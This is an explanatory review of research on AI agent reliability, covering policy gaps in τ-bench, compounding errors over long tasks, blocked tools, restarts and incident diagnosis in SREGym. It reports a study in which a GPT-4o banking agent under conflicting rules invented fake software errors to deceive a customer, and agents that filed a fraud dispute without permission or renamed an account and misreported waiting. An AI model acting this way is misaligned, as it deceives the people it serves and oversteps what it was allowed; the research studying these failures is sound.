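At the launch in March 2026, the best score was 25.5%. When agents received exactly the documents each task required, the best score rose only to 39.7%, by Claude Opus 4.5. Finding the rules was therefore only part of the difficulty. Agents also had to work out how several rules combined and apply them in the right order.

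Scores have risen a lot since then. Qwen3.8 Max now leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. These agents have to search for the documents, yet they beat the best score at launch by an agent that was given them. The two sets of tests used different set-ups, but a gap of more than 11 points probably reflects real progress. Consistency is harder to judge because the latest figure for repeated tries comes from a weaker model. In Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% of the tasks on one try and 20.6% on all four tries.

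Sierra also found that weak agents searched once at the start and relied on those results. Strong agents searched again when the customer mentioned something new, such as a medical emergency, that might call for a different procedure. They did this without searching more overall. GPT-5.5 averaged 9 searches per task, compared with about 19 for GPT-5.2, but its searches were better aimed. Many agents also failed by doing too much. Some took the right actions and then added another without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute after ordering a replacement card.

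### When the written rule is wrong

Everything the agent needs for these banking tasks is somewhere in the documents, and two reviewers checked this for every task. The shop with the broken chair has no such document. Choi and colleagues describe this kind of problem by comparing two policies, each of which either permits or forbids any action in any situation. The specified policy, π_spec, is what the written documents imply. The required policy, π_req, is what the organisation actually wants. The policy gap is the set of all situations σ and actions a on which they disagree:

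Gap = { (σ, a) : π_spec(σ, a) ≠ π_req(σ, a) }

The chair case is one such pair: σ is a customer with a broken chair and a is sending an identical one.

Choi and colleagues count it as an execution failure when an agent breaks a written rule, perhaps because it overlooked the rule, and as an alignment failure when the agent correctly follows a rule that is wrong. Better models should have fewer execution failures but not necessarily fewer alignment failures, since an agent that follows instructions more faithfully will also do so when the instructions are bad.

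Choi and colleagues found three kinds of gap in the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench:

- Ambiguous scope: the airline's policy gives insured passengers a full refund if they cancel for health or weather reasons. Agents treat these as the only valid reasons, while the answer key treats them as examples of unforeseen circumstances.
- Missing exception: the shop's exchange rule leaves out an exception for defective goods, which would cover the chair and also a cracked helmet in one of the new variants.
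- False dependency: the airline's policy offers compensation to certain customers if their flight was delayed and they want to change or cancel the booking. A silver member who complains about a delay but wants to keep the booking gets nothing under the literal rule. According to the answer key, the wish to change or cancel is irrelevant.

Each task with a gap had three variants: a simpler one, one with a different customer and a more complicated one. This gave 21 airline tasks and 9 retail tasks. The table shows success on a single try. In the memory columns, the agent could draw on earlier tasks, and a variant always came right after the original task with the same gap.

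| | Original tasks, no memory | Variants, no memory | Variants, ReasoningBank | Variants, PolicyBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, airline | 66% | 1% | 23% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, airline | 62% | 30% | 45% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, retail | 82% | 31% | 64% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, retail | 87% | 47% | 45% | 78% |

ReasoningBank, an existing method, stores written lessons from an agent's successes and failures. Two other existing methods learn only from successes, so they can't detect that a rule is wrong. With Gemini 3 Pro on the airline variants, these two had success rates of 1% and 2%, which is where Choi and colleagues get the "near-zero" success they report for existing methods. In every other combination of model, domain and method, existing methods scored between 23% and 64%.

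PolicyBank, the paper's own method, keeps a separate entry for each kind of action, such as cancelling an insured booking. Each entry lists when the action applies, what the agent must check and who is eligible. After each task, a second model reads the conversation and a developer's feedback, then adds or revises entries. The agent looks up the entries during later conversations.

To set an upper limit, Choi and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the correct rule as written by a person. It then solved 90% of the airline variants, up from 1%, which is strong evidence that the model could do the tasks and lacked only the rule. PolicyBank reached 74%, closing 82% of the gap between 1% and 90%. It closed only 55% of the gap in consistency, measured as the share of variants solved in all four tries. That share was 0% without memory, 48% with PolicyBank and 87% with the human-written rules.

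Most of the improvement depends on a person explaining the mistake. When the developer's feedback was only "pass" or "fail", PolicyBank solved 31% of the airline variants on a single try and none in all four tries. The first customer to encounter a gap doesn't benefit, because the explanation comes afterwards. A correction can also make a rule too broad. After PolicyBank learned to accept more reasons for insurance refunds, the agent approved a cancellation that didn't qualify, and another correction had to narrow the rule.

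The near-zero scores without memory don't show how often agents fail when a rule is missing. To find gaps, Choi and colleagues looked through tasks that four leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, consistently failed. They then kept the tasks in which the written policy appeared to be at fault. If an agent had guessed the company's wishes correctly on a task, they would have left that task out of the test.

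Some of these may also be errors rather than gaps, because τ-bench's answer key supplies the "required" policy and could be wrong. The key is convincing for the chair, since hardly any shop would refuse to replace broken goods. It is much less convincing for the insurance example, where one variant expects a full refund for a customer whose reason is a "change of plans". Many insurers would refuse that refund, and an agent that does the same may well be doing what a real airline would want.

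The agent cannot settle this from the text. On a generous reading, both rules are worded a little too narrowly, but the shop would presumably want that reading and the airline might not. An agent will sometimes give away money if it always reads rules generously, and it will refuse some good requests if it always reads them literally. Someone with authority has to decide the cases that the written policy doesn't settle.

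### When no honest reply is allowed

Rules can also conflict. Companies often write an agent's instructions separately, each for a good reason, and may not notice that an unusual case makes it impossible to follow them all. Suppose an agent must help every customer with billing, must not show billing data until it has checked a password, must not send customers elsewhere and must not reveal its rules. If the password system fails, any honest answer breaks at least one rule.

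In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), JPMorgan researchers Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo describe an early test of a banking agent built on GPT-4o and given similar rules. A user threatened to end the agent's connection unless it gave out information. The agent replied with a convincing but fake software error message, complete with memory addresses, and did so twice more when the user persisted. When the user offered a one-time password, the agent resumed working normally.

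To study this more systematically, they had a second model play a frustrated customer and removed the agent's honest ways out one by one. At the first four of nine levels of pressure, they found no invented faults in 360 turns. Instead, the agent dropped its assigned role, sent the customer elsewhere or revealed data from its instructions. The researchers class revealing the data as an honest way out, though a bank would be unlikely to want it. At later levels, they removed the data, penalised the agent for dropping its role and eventually forbade it to take back anything it had said.

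GPT-4o then began to invent obstacles. In one conversation, it blamed a slow hand-off between the customer records and a "billing module", though its instructions mentioned only a screen with a loading symbol. Such inventions appeared in six of eight 60-turn sessions, in between 1 and 30 turns of each. In a few single trials, the researchers supplied the correct billing data partway through. The agent used the data if it had not yet invented anything, but ignored it after several turns of invention.

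These results don't show how often agents do this in practice. Rodríguez and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and their instructions encouraged the behaviour. One level of the instructions allowed "plausible explanations", the next hinted at the strategy, and a later one showed the agent fragments of error codes to complete. Most customers would also give up long before 60 turns. The researchers argue that ordinary safeguards combined with a broken database could produce the same conflict by accident. That seems plausible, but they haven't tested it.

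One agent in the study played a compliance officer, whose formal manner let it say that it was not authorised to comment. It invented no faults at the level of pressure where agents in the bank's four other divisions began to do so. So it is probably worth the small effort of giving every agent at least one truthful reply that its rules always permit, such as "I can't do this, and I'm passing you to a colleague."

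### Simulated customers and real ones

Most of this evidence comes from conversations in which a language model plays the customer. Ng and colleagues asked people with at least two years' experience in service jobs to rate 200 conversations from their study, and the simulated customers scored 4.12 out of 5 for realism. This shows the conversations look plausible to people who know the work, but not that real customers would have behaved the same way.

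Changing the model that played the customer made little difference to the strongest agents but mattered more for some of the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.73 with GPT-5 as the customer and 3.23 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a difference as large as GPT-5's gain from written procedures. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 3.09 to 2.78 with the same change, which reversed the order of the two agents. Small differences in ServiceBench scores are therefore weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

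Simulated customers may also be too easy to satisfy. In the main test, they accepted a resolution from GPT-5 in about 97% of conversations, although its handling averaged only 3.6 out of 5. Each simulated customer also has a consistent story to draw on, while a real customer may have forgotten which email address they used, or may exaggerate to get a refund. The original complaints on X came mostly from customers of large American brands who were willing to complain in public, so they may not represent customers in general.

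Some findings depend on the simulation much less than others. The tests with two reservations used a single request and no simulated customer, so customer realism doesn't affect the figures for what agents do when they see one record or two. Supplying a missing airline rule has such a large effect that a different style of customer would be unlikely to remove it. The findings on when agents offer compensation are more doubtful, because the timing depends on how quickly the customer reveals the facts. ServiceBench also includes no human staff for comparison, and people in call centres may offer vouchers early too.

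Companies use agents with real customers but publish few details. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. (From January 2027, California will require businesses to try to connect customers with a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).) Klarna's experience fits the idea that agents do well on common requests and worse on the rest, but a general drop in quality would have led to the same decision.

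PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that shoppers at L'Oréal's YSL Beauty and Kiehl's brands can now track orders and get answers from AI tools, while human advisers have their own AI tool. Advisers used to need about ten minutes and 15 screens to issue a discount code, and now they type a request. The average time spent on each case has fallen by 64%, but if most cases are routine, the average could fall almost as far even if unusual complaints took longer than before.

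## How one error spreads through a long task

An agent that opens the wrong customer's account at the start of a task can do everything afterwards correctly and still refund the wrong person. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make such a mistake. An early mistake can also make later ones more likely, which is known as compounding error. Unusual cases often take more steps than routine ones, so they are more prone to both problems.

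### The arithmetic of fifty steps

If a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failure ruins the task, the chance of finishing is pⁿ. Over 50 steps, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 60.5% of its tasks. At 95% per step, it finishes 7.7%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to show that the chance of finishing a task drops to s after ln(s) / ln(p) steps, where p is the chance of getting each step right. For an even chance of finishing, a task can be about 69 steps long at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. Improving accuracy on each step by 0.9 percentage points therefore allows tasks ten times as long with the same chance of finishing.

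The formula is too pessimistic if the agent can repair its mistakes. If it catches and repairs a share r of them, each step works as if its reliability were

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

With p = 0.95 and r = 80%, p′ is 1 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99, so the agent does as well as one that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nothing. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing is:

| Step reliability | No repair | Half of errors repaired | 80% repaired |
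|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7.7% | 28.2% | 60.5% |
| 99% | 60.5% | 77.8% | 90.5% |

An unusual case may need more steps. The agent may also get more of those steps wrong, and it may miss more of its errors because it doesn't know what a correct result looks like. In an invented example, a routine case has 10 steps, and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time and repairs 80% of its errors, so it succeeds in 98% of such cases. If an unusual case has 20 steps, and the agent gets each step right 95% of the time and repairs 40% of its errors, the success rate falls to 54%.

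### Why the steps are not independent

Real tasks also differ in difficulty, so a single value of p can mislead. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B eight times on each of 150 software-repair tasks, and it succeeded in 68% of the runs. If its chance of success had been 68% on every task, the agent would have solved about 7 tasks all eight times. It actually solved 77 every time and 28 never.

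An early mistake can put an agent in a situation it would never have met otherwise. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up. It then sent its question to a different colleague and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Training data presumably contains few examples of what to do after such a mistake.

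Ross and Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010 for systems that learn by imitating an expert. Suppose the system picks the wrong action with probability ε at each step, as long as it is in situations the expert would have reached. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates their result: over n steps, the system's loss compared with the expert is at most of the order of the smaller of n and εn². The square appears because the system may never get back on track. If an error at some step also ruins every step after it, the expected number of ruined steps is at most

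ε · (n + (n − 1) + … + 1) = ε · n(n + 1) / 2

With ε = 1% and 50 steps, about 13 steps are ruined, compared with half a step if each error affected only its own step. Doubling the length to 100 steps raises the number of ruined steps to about 50.

This is a worst case, and later work has narrowed the conditions under which it applies. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that changing how training measures error may remove the harmful effect of task length when a system chooses from a fixed list of actions. Errors can grow much faster in continuous control, such as steering a robot arm. Language models choose from a fixed list of text fragments, so they are in the more favourable group. Many have also been trained by trial and error, which lets them practise recovering from their own mistakes.

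### An agent's own errors in its context

A mistake also stays in the agent's context, the text that the model reads before each step. To test whether this matters, Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning. The model gets a list of common words, each with a number. At every turn it receives one word and has to add that word's number to a running total.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns more than half the time. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors a history contained, the worse the models did. Larger models coped better with length alone, and the largest were almost perfect after a history without errors, but they too did worse when the history contained errors.

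Qwen3 models that reason before answering were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their previous answers were wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that trial-and-error training made these models less likely to continue a pattern, or that they work out each turn afresh.

Agents still show the effect, however. In *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B did simulated household tasks, and the researchers inserted failed actions into its history partway through without changing the household. This lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than inserting harmless text of the same length. In the same household, GPT-5.1 succeeded in 80.5% of runs with no failed actions and 33.3% of runs with at least one. Most of that much larger gap may be because harder tasks cause both failed actions and failed runs.

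The best evidence on newer models comes from *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 319 unfinished runs in which an agent filling in a plan had entered a wrong value, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. With the history unchanged, the model that took over got 50% of the next few entries right. When the researchers rewrote the history to show the agent entering the correct value, but left the wrong value in the plan, the score fell to 44%. This suggests that these models don't mainly copy errors they see in the history. If they did, removing the error from the history should have helped. A truthful note that pointed out the error and gave the correct value raised the score to 66%, compared with 51% for an empty note, though most of that gain was on the entry whose correct value the note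 supplied.

Unlike the simpler models of 2025, the newer reasoning models probably don't repeat errors just because their history contains them. They can still go wrong by treating a false statement in that history as true.

### PlanBench-XL: blocking the obvious route

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope when a tool they need stops working properly. It has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. In one task, the agent knows only the number of a delivery attempt and has to find the payment method for the purchase. One tool looks up the shipment number from the delivery attempt, another looks up the order from the shipment, and so on. Every task needs at least five such calls. The agent can't see the full list of tools, so it has to search for the ones it needs. It has up to 100 turns for each task.

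With nothing blocked, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right answer in 77.1% of tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 63.1%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 52.2% and GPT-5.4 in 51.9%. The margin of error is about 5 points, so the last two are too close to separate. Llama 3.3 70B scored 19.0%, and the other five models, all small, scored 3.1% or less. The scoring is strict. In one published example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the correct payment number but failed because it had looked up the customer's default payment method instead of the one used for that purchase.

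Liu and colleagues then replaced some of the useful tools, always leaving at least one route to the answer. Suppose the agent needs a tool that returns the status of a refund. Its replacement does one of three things:

- It gives an error message, such as "endpoint unavailable".
- It silently returns a wrong value, such as a refund status of "tuna".
- It does a different job, such as returning the status of the order.

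In the main blocked setting, which mixes all three and usually leaves one route, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 51.90% to about 30%. When only the longest route remained, accuracy fell to 11.36%, so the long detour lowered it by almost as much as the blocking itself.

Silent wrong values did more damage than either of the other replacements in all four models compared. An error message gives the agent nothing to pass on, and no agent used one as an input to a later call. But agents reused silent wrong values in 42.2% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 55.9%. Each later call can then look correct while the agent moves further from the answer. The misleading substitutes caused little trouble because their descriptions stated what they did, and GPT-5.4 never called one. Liu and colleagues designed the silent values to be impossible or absurd, so a plausible wrong value might well be even harder to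 catch.

Long detours are harder partly because each extra call can fail. If each call has a 90% chance of succeeding, a five-call route works 59% of the time and a ten-call route 35%. Agents also tended to choose tools from their latest searches. In failed runs on the unblocked tasks, they had already found a useful tool before 78% of their unhelpful calls, but often several searches earlier. Telling agents to keep looking whenever they were about to stop with a wrong answer raised most models' accuracy by less than 5 points.

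In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures without blocking, the agent made some progress, took a wrong turn and never made progress again. Across four models, only 3.0% of failures included a partial recovery. Agents may recover more often than this suggests, because the sample contains only failures, and an agent that recovered fully would have succeeded.

The models also failed in different ways. This table leaves out runs that ended in formatting errors:

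| Model | Most common ending of a failed run | Nothing blocked | Tools blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Says it cannot find the answer | 77% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gives a wrong value | 59% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Gives a wrong value | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Keeps searching | 91% | 85% |

GPT-5.4 gave up even though it was told that every task had a solution. For a real shop, giving up is much safer than a confident wrong answer. Current models are some way ahead of GPT-5.4 and would probably score higher, and all the tasks are artificial and from one industry. But the difference between visible and silent failures seems likely to hold more widely, because it depends on what the agent can read as well as on how capable it is.

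### Checks after each step

The easiest remedy, asking a model to check its own work, isn't reliable. When Sinha and colleagues had models recheck the total at every turn, Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks added so much text that the models filled their context windows sooner and then did worse. Qwen3's thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

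Checking against outside evidence is more promising. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* covers 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A separate checker that read the record could have found these contradictions. In *PIVOT* (2026), a system for planning trips, checking the finished plan against the customer's requirements contributed more than any other component. Liu and colleagues propose checking whether each suspicious value is plausible and confirming it with a second tool. This should catch the "tuna" error, but they haven't tested it.

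Preventing errors also helps. *The Cost of Failure* reports that Qwen3-8B succeeded on 41.2% of the household tasks when training rewarded valid tool calls as well as finished tasks, compared with 31.2% when training rewarded only finished tasks.

### Restarting from a clean state

If errors in the context cause further errors, it should help to discard the failed attempt and begin again. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) compares the two options mathematically. Let p₀ be the chance of success on a fresh attempt and p₁ the lower chance when a failed attempt is still in the context. Over K attempts, the chances of at least one success are:

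- Fresh each time: 1 − (1 − p₀)^K
- Failures kept: 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

With values meant to represent software repair (p₀ = 76.1%, p₁ = 11.3%, K = 3), these come to 98.6% and 81.2%, so fresh attempts solve about 21% more tasks. This gain is calculated rather than measured in a trial, and it is probably too high. Tasks that fail once tend to be harder, so a fresh second attempt would usually have less than a 76.1% chance of success.

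Shen and colleagues measured how an agent's chance of success changed during 47 failed runs. They restored the exact state of the computer at many points in each run and let the agent continue repeatedly from there. In one run, the share of continuations that succeeded fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 at step 6, when the agent searched for the wrong piece of code. The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through a run, usually when the agent was only reading. But in 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over several steps, and no single mistake explained the failure.

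In 30 of these runs, the researchers identified a point, on average after seven steps, where restarting looked better than continuing. Actual restarts with the remaining budget succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% for continuing. Finding such points took about 331 continuations per run, so a company would need a way to find them with much less computation.

AI judges can't yet reliably identify the first mistake in a run. Shen and colleagues asked four models to mark it in each run, and estimated that restarting there would lower the success rate by 3 to 8 points. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, so an agent that restarted at those points would have thrown away good work. Claude annotated the 95 failed runs, so the figures from them also call for caution.

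A restart also has to clean up the agent's earlier work, not only its context. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) reports a test in which coding agents got a fresh context but kept their old files, including any wrong edits. Their runs ended differently, but they succeeded no more often and cost more. In *SWE-Residual* (2026), three agents took over partly finished work on tasks they had completed from a clean start, and failed between 62% and 81% of the time. Some of the clean-start successes must have been lucky, so the agents would have failed some of these tasks on a second clean start too, but luck is unlikely to explain failure rates that high.

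### Actions that cannot be undone

Some errors can't be fixed by restarting the agent. An agent that goes back to an earlier point in its work may send a payment again because it no longer has a record of the first one. Claude judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In most of the others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

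Pakhomov and colleagues measured how often a false record leads an agent to repeat an action. In one experiment, an agent had added an entry to a database, but the researchers changed the confirmation to say that the operation had failed and no data had changed. Claude Sonnet 5 then took over and added the entry again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% when the confirmation was true. Repeating the action was reasonable given what the model had read, but if the entry had been a payment, the customer would have paid twice.

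Ordinary software prevents this by giving each request a unique code and ignoring duplicates. That works less well with agents, because the model writes the request again and may word it differently, so the codes may not match. A safer design has the payment system check whether the order already has a refund and require approval for large or permanent changes. Zhao and colleagues added a limit of this kind to the simulated shop, an address check that kept agents out of the wrong customer's account.

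## Several failures at the same time

An agent can carry out every step correctly and still fail because its environment has more than one fault. In the invented outage, for example, freeing space on the full disk does not fix the network fault. Most research on such cases concerns online services, because researchers can build a test copy of a service and break parts of it on purpose, a method known as fault injection.

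### From symptom to repair

A large online service usually consists of many small programs, or microservices, that send each other requests. When a customer pays for an order, one program may check the stock, another the address and another the card. The programs produce logs (lines of text about events), metrics (measurements such as memory use) and traces (records of the route one request takes through the programs).

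An incident begins with a symptom, such as an alert that payments are failing. The engineer on duty looks for the cause, which may be several programs away. The engineer then makes a repair, such as correcting a setting or restarting a program, and checks that customers can pay again. Finding the cause and making the repair are separate skills, and an agent can have one without the other.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways failures can combine. One is concurrent failures, which are independent but happen at the same time. Suppose that in the invented outage, the network fault stops a third of requests from reaching the database, and the full disk makes 60% of the others fail. In total, 73% of requests fail (1/3 + 2/3 × 60%). Freeing up the disk brings this down to 33%, which looks like success. If the agent fixes the network fault first, the failure rate drops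 only to 60%. That repair is just as necessary, but it seems to have done little, so the agent might well undo it and look for another cause.

Correlated failures share a cause, such as a database that several programs depend on. There really is a single root cause here, but an agent can miss it by looking only at the programs that report errors. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), some agents read about database errors in the logs of other programs and blamed those programs instead of the shared database. An agent also can't know in advance whether three failing programs mean three faults or one. (A shared cause may also lead many agents to ask for human help at once.)

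A metastable failure continues after its trigger has gone because the system has entered a state, usually overload, that sustains itself. An agent that looks for a recent event may correctly identify the trigger but find that it is already over, with nothing left to repair. If the agent looks only at the present state, it sees an overloaded system with no obvious cause.

### The wrong port and the missing monitor

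SREGym contains 90 problems in live test systems. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running. Agents can read a system's records and run commands that change the system. They submit a written diagnosis and then attempt a repair.

A language model marks the diagnosis using nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether it names the right program and the exact wrong setting. To pass, a diagnosis needs at least seven favourable answers. The model's verdict matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. A separate program tests whether the system has recovered.

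One problem combines two faults in a small social network. A wrong setting prevents Kubernetes, the software that assigns programs to machines, from placing a monitoring program on any machine, so that program never starts. The service that supplies user IDs also has the wrong network port, the number other programs use to reach it. Requests to that service fail, and so do the users' requests that depend on it.

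An agent that lists all the programs will probably notice the monitor first, because Kubernetes shows it as waiting to start. The user-ID service may look healthy in the same list because it is running. An agent that corrects the scheduling setting fixes the monitor and sees it start, but users still get errors.

A better approach starts from the users' failed requests. The agent follows one to the user-ID service, compares the service's port with the one other programs expect, corrects it and confirms that requests succeed before dealing with the monitor. Clark and colleagues designed the problem to test whether agents understand severity, since users never see the monitor. But the monitor also collects traces, so while it is down the agent may have less evidence about where requests fail.

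### The retry storm

In another problem, Clark and colleagues set the programs of a hotel-booking site to wait only 50 milliseconds for a reply and then retry up to 30 times. They send the site 3,000 requests a second, which it can just about handle, and then briefly load its processors with other work. Replies take longer than 50 milliseconds, and all the programs start retrying together.

A simplified calculation shows why the site doesn't recover. If every attempt fails, each request leads to 31 attempts, so 3,000 requests a second become 93,000 attempts. If the site can answer 5,000 attempts a second, it can answer 250 in 50 milliseconds, so a new attempt gets its answer too late once more than 250 are waiting. At 93,000 attempts a second, a queue of that length forms in about 3 milliseconds. The site then spends all its time answering programs that have stopped waiting, and those programs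 keep retrying.

When the extra processor work ends, the site can again answer 5,000 attempts a second, but it still receives 93,000. In this simplified picture, a restart would clear the queue and bring the site back. But the next short slowdown could start another retry storm unless somebody also corrects the timeout and retry settings.

The metastable problems in SREGym pair a bad setting of this kind with a limit on resources such as processor time or memory. The limit produces no error messages, so the agent has to inspect the configuration to find it. In the published runs, agents reliably found the bad setting, but none identified both conditions. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, once found the limit and then dismissed the bad setting as a side effect. In another run, an agent noticed a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two programs and concluded that somebody had slowed the network.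 The real cause was a setting that made programs clear their memory far too often.

Agents sometimes repaired these failures anyway, by correcting the bad setting and restarting the affected programs. This helps users at the time, but the system probably remains vulnerable if the limit is still there.

### Scores on familiar and new failures

Clark and colleagues tested four combinations of agent and model, three times on each problem. The agents were Claude Code and Codex, which are general coding agents, and Stratus, which members of the same team built for this work. They diagnosed the problem correctly in 38.1% to 72.6% of runs and repaired it correctly in 40.4% to 78.5%, depending on the agent and whether the researchers added noise. The noise consisted of harmless disturbances, such as an unrelated program that crashes and recovers by itself.

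The table compares 34 problems from earlier tests, most of which have a single fault in an application, with 13 problems of kinds new in SREGym. All figures are for runs without noise.

| | Diagnosis, earlier → new | Repair, earlier → new | Both, earlier → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% → 38.5% | 71.6% → 74.4% | 60.8% → 28.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 76.5% → 25.6% | 66.7% → 41.0% | 57.8% → 15.4% |
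| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 70.6% → 33.3% | 83.3% → 59.0% | 63.7% → 17.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 42.2% → 15.4% | 46.1% → 12.8% | 27.5% → 10.3% |

Every agent's diagnostic accuracy fell sharply on the new failures, but Claude Code repaired them as often as the old ones. Across all problems, agents that made a wrong diagnosis still repaired the failure 22% to 62% of the time. Some recognised a symptom and applied the usual remedy, and others kept trying until something worked.

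These figures don't isolate the effect of simultaneous failures. The 13 new problems also include single faults in unfamiliar places, such as a disk that intermittently fails to read. Agents blamed the application and never suggested checking the disk. The sample is also small, with 13 problems and three tries at each. Claude Code got both parts right in 11 of 39 runs without noise and in 19 of 39 with it. Noise is unlikely to have helped, so chance must have a large effect on these scores. With noise, Claude Code scored almost as well on the new problems as on the earlier ones (48.7% against 52.0%), but Codex and Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 still scored much lower on the new ones.

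There is better evidence that agents tend to treat the first plausible oddity as the cause of a failure, a habit that makes simultaneous failures dangerous. Noise lowered every agent's overall diagnosis score by 2 to 11 points, and judging from the transcripts, this habit seems to be the reason. In one problem, the front page of a shop lacked a setting it needed, but Stratus and Claude Code never looked at the front page in any run. Stratus blamed another program's low memory limit, and Claude Code blamed the tracing software.

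In another problem, a database had the wrong password. One agent repeatedly mentioned the command that sets the password but still blamed a lack of memory. An agent that does this would find at most one of two simultaneous faults. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may investigate for longer before settling on a cause.

### A correct location with an incomplete explanation

Wang and colleagues test diagnosis on frozen copies of failing systems, so that every agent can see exactly the same evidence. Their 754 cases cover 57 types of fault in two systems, a shop with 11 microservices and a train-booking site with 41. An answer counts as correct only if it names both the faulty component and the type of fault. These are some of the scores for the booking site:

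| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 89% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 73% | 56% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 79% | 63% | 29% |

Six of the eleven models solved none of the hard cases on this site, and the other five solved some. These cases involve slow networks, lost data or overloaded processors. Every program can look healthy, and many become slow together, so the agent has to tell the source from the programs it affects. By contrast, an easy fault often produces a message that almost names the cause. GPT-5, which is well behind current models, solved 45% of the hard cases in the smaller shop.

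Wang and colleagues inject one fault per case, so these scores measure hidden faults, not simultaneous ones. Their analysis of evidence is more relevant to simultaneous failures. GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis without collecting all the supporting evidence in 33.1% of cases in the shop and 29.4% on the booking site. In one investigation, an agent correctly reported that a program was using the wrong port for a database. It had confirmed that the connection failed but never looked up which port the database used.

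Wang and colleagues checked 100 such investigations by hand. In 73, the agent stopped at a telling error message without tracing it to its source. An agent can skip this step and still get full marks when there is only one fault, but when there are two, the skipped step might have revealed the other.

*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents understand how a fault spread. The researchers reconstructed the true route of the fault in 500 incidents and compared it with the accounts in 5,000 diagnostic runs, using nine agents and two models. An agent's account is a set of links, each saying that trouble passed from one program to another. If E is that set and E* is the true one, the score is

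2 · |E ∩ E*| / (|E| + |E*|)

For example, if the true route has three links and the agent reports three, two of them correct, it scores 2 × 2 / (3 + 3) = 0.67. No agent averaged above 0.67, even counting only the runs in which it named the right source. Agents did better at listing the affected programs, averaging up to 0.83 on a similar score.

To decide whether it has finished, an agent can check that the proposed fault has a route to every symptom. If the fault has no route to one of them, there may be another fault. An agent that assumes the links without checking them can't use this test.

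Lu and colleagues also coded 154 failed runs by one agent, ThinkDepth.ai. In 54% of the failures with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 68% of those with Qwen3.5-Plus, the agent had never tested a link it claimed. In 30% and 44%, respectively, it had taken missing data or a flat line as a sign of health, although a crashed program also stops reporting errors. A better model raised accuracy in locating the source from 79.2% to 90.0%, but barely improved the score for links in correct runs.

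### Added checks and free-ranging agents

Lu and colleagues used these findings to build DiagGuard, a set of prompts and tools that adds checks to an existing agent. Before the investigation, the agent receives a list of mistakes to avoid and an overview of the available data. Before answering, it has to reconcile its answer with the evidence it collected.

DiagGuard raised the share of correct locations in all fourteen combinations of agent, model and test set, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. Both extremes come from a set of only 57 incidents, so they represent 2 and 20 more correct answers, and the agent with the largest gain had started at 3.5%. The results from 400 other incidents, which ThinkDepth.ai tried five times each with the model Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, are more reliable. Its average accuracy rose from 43.5% to 52.5%, but it used 80% more text. The checks made agents more thorough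 but didn't reduce one common misreading, in which the agent confuses the program that makes a request with the one that receives it.

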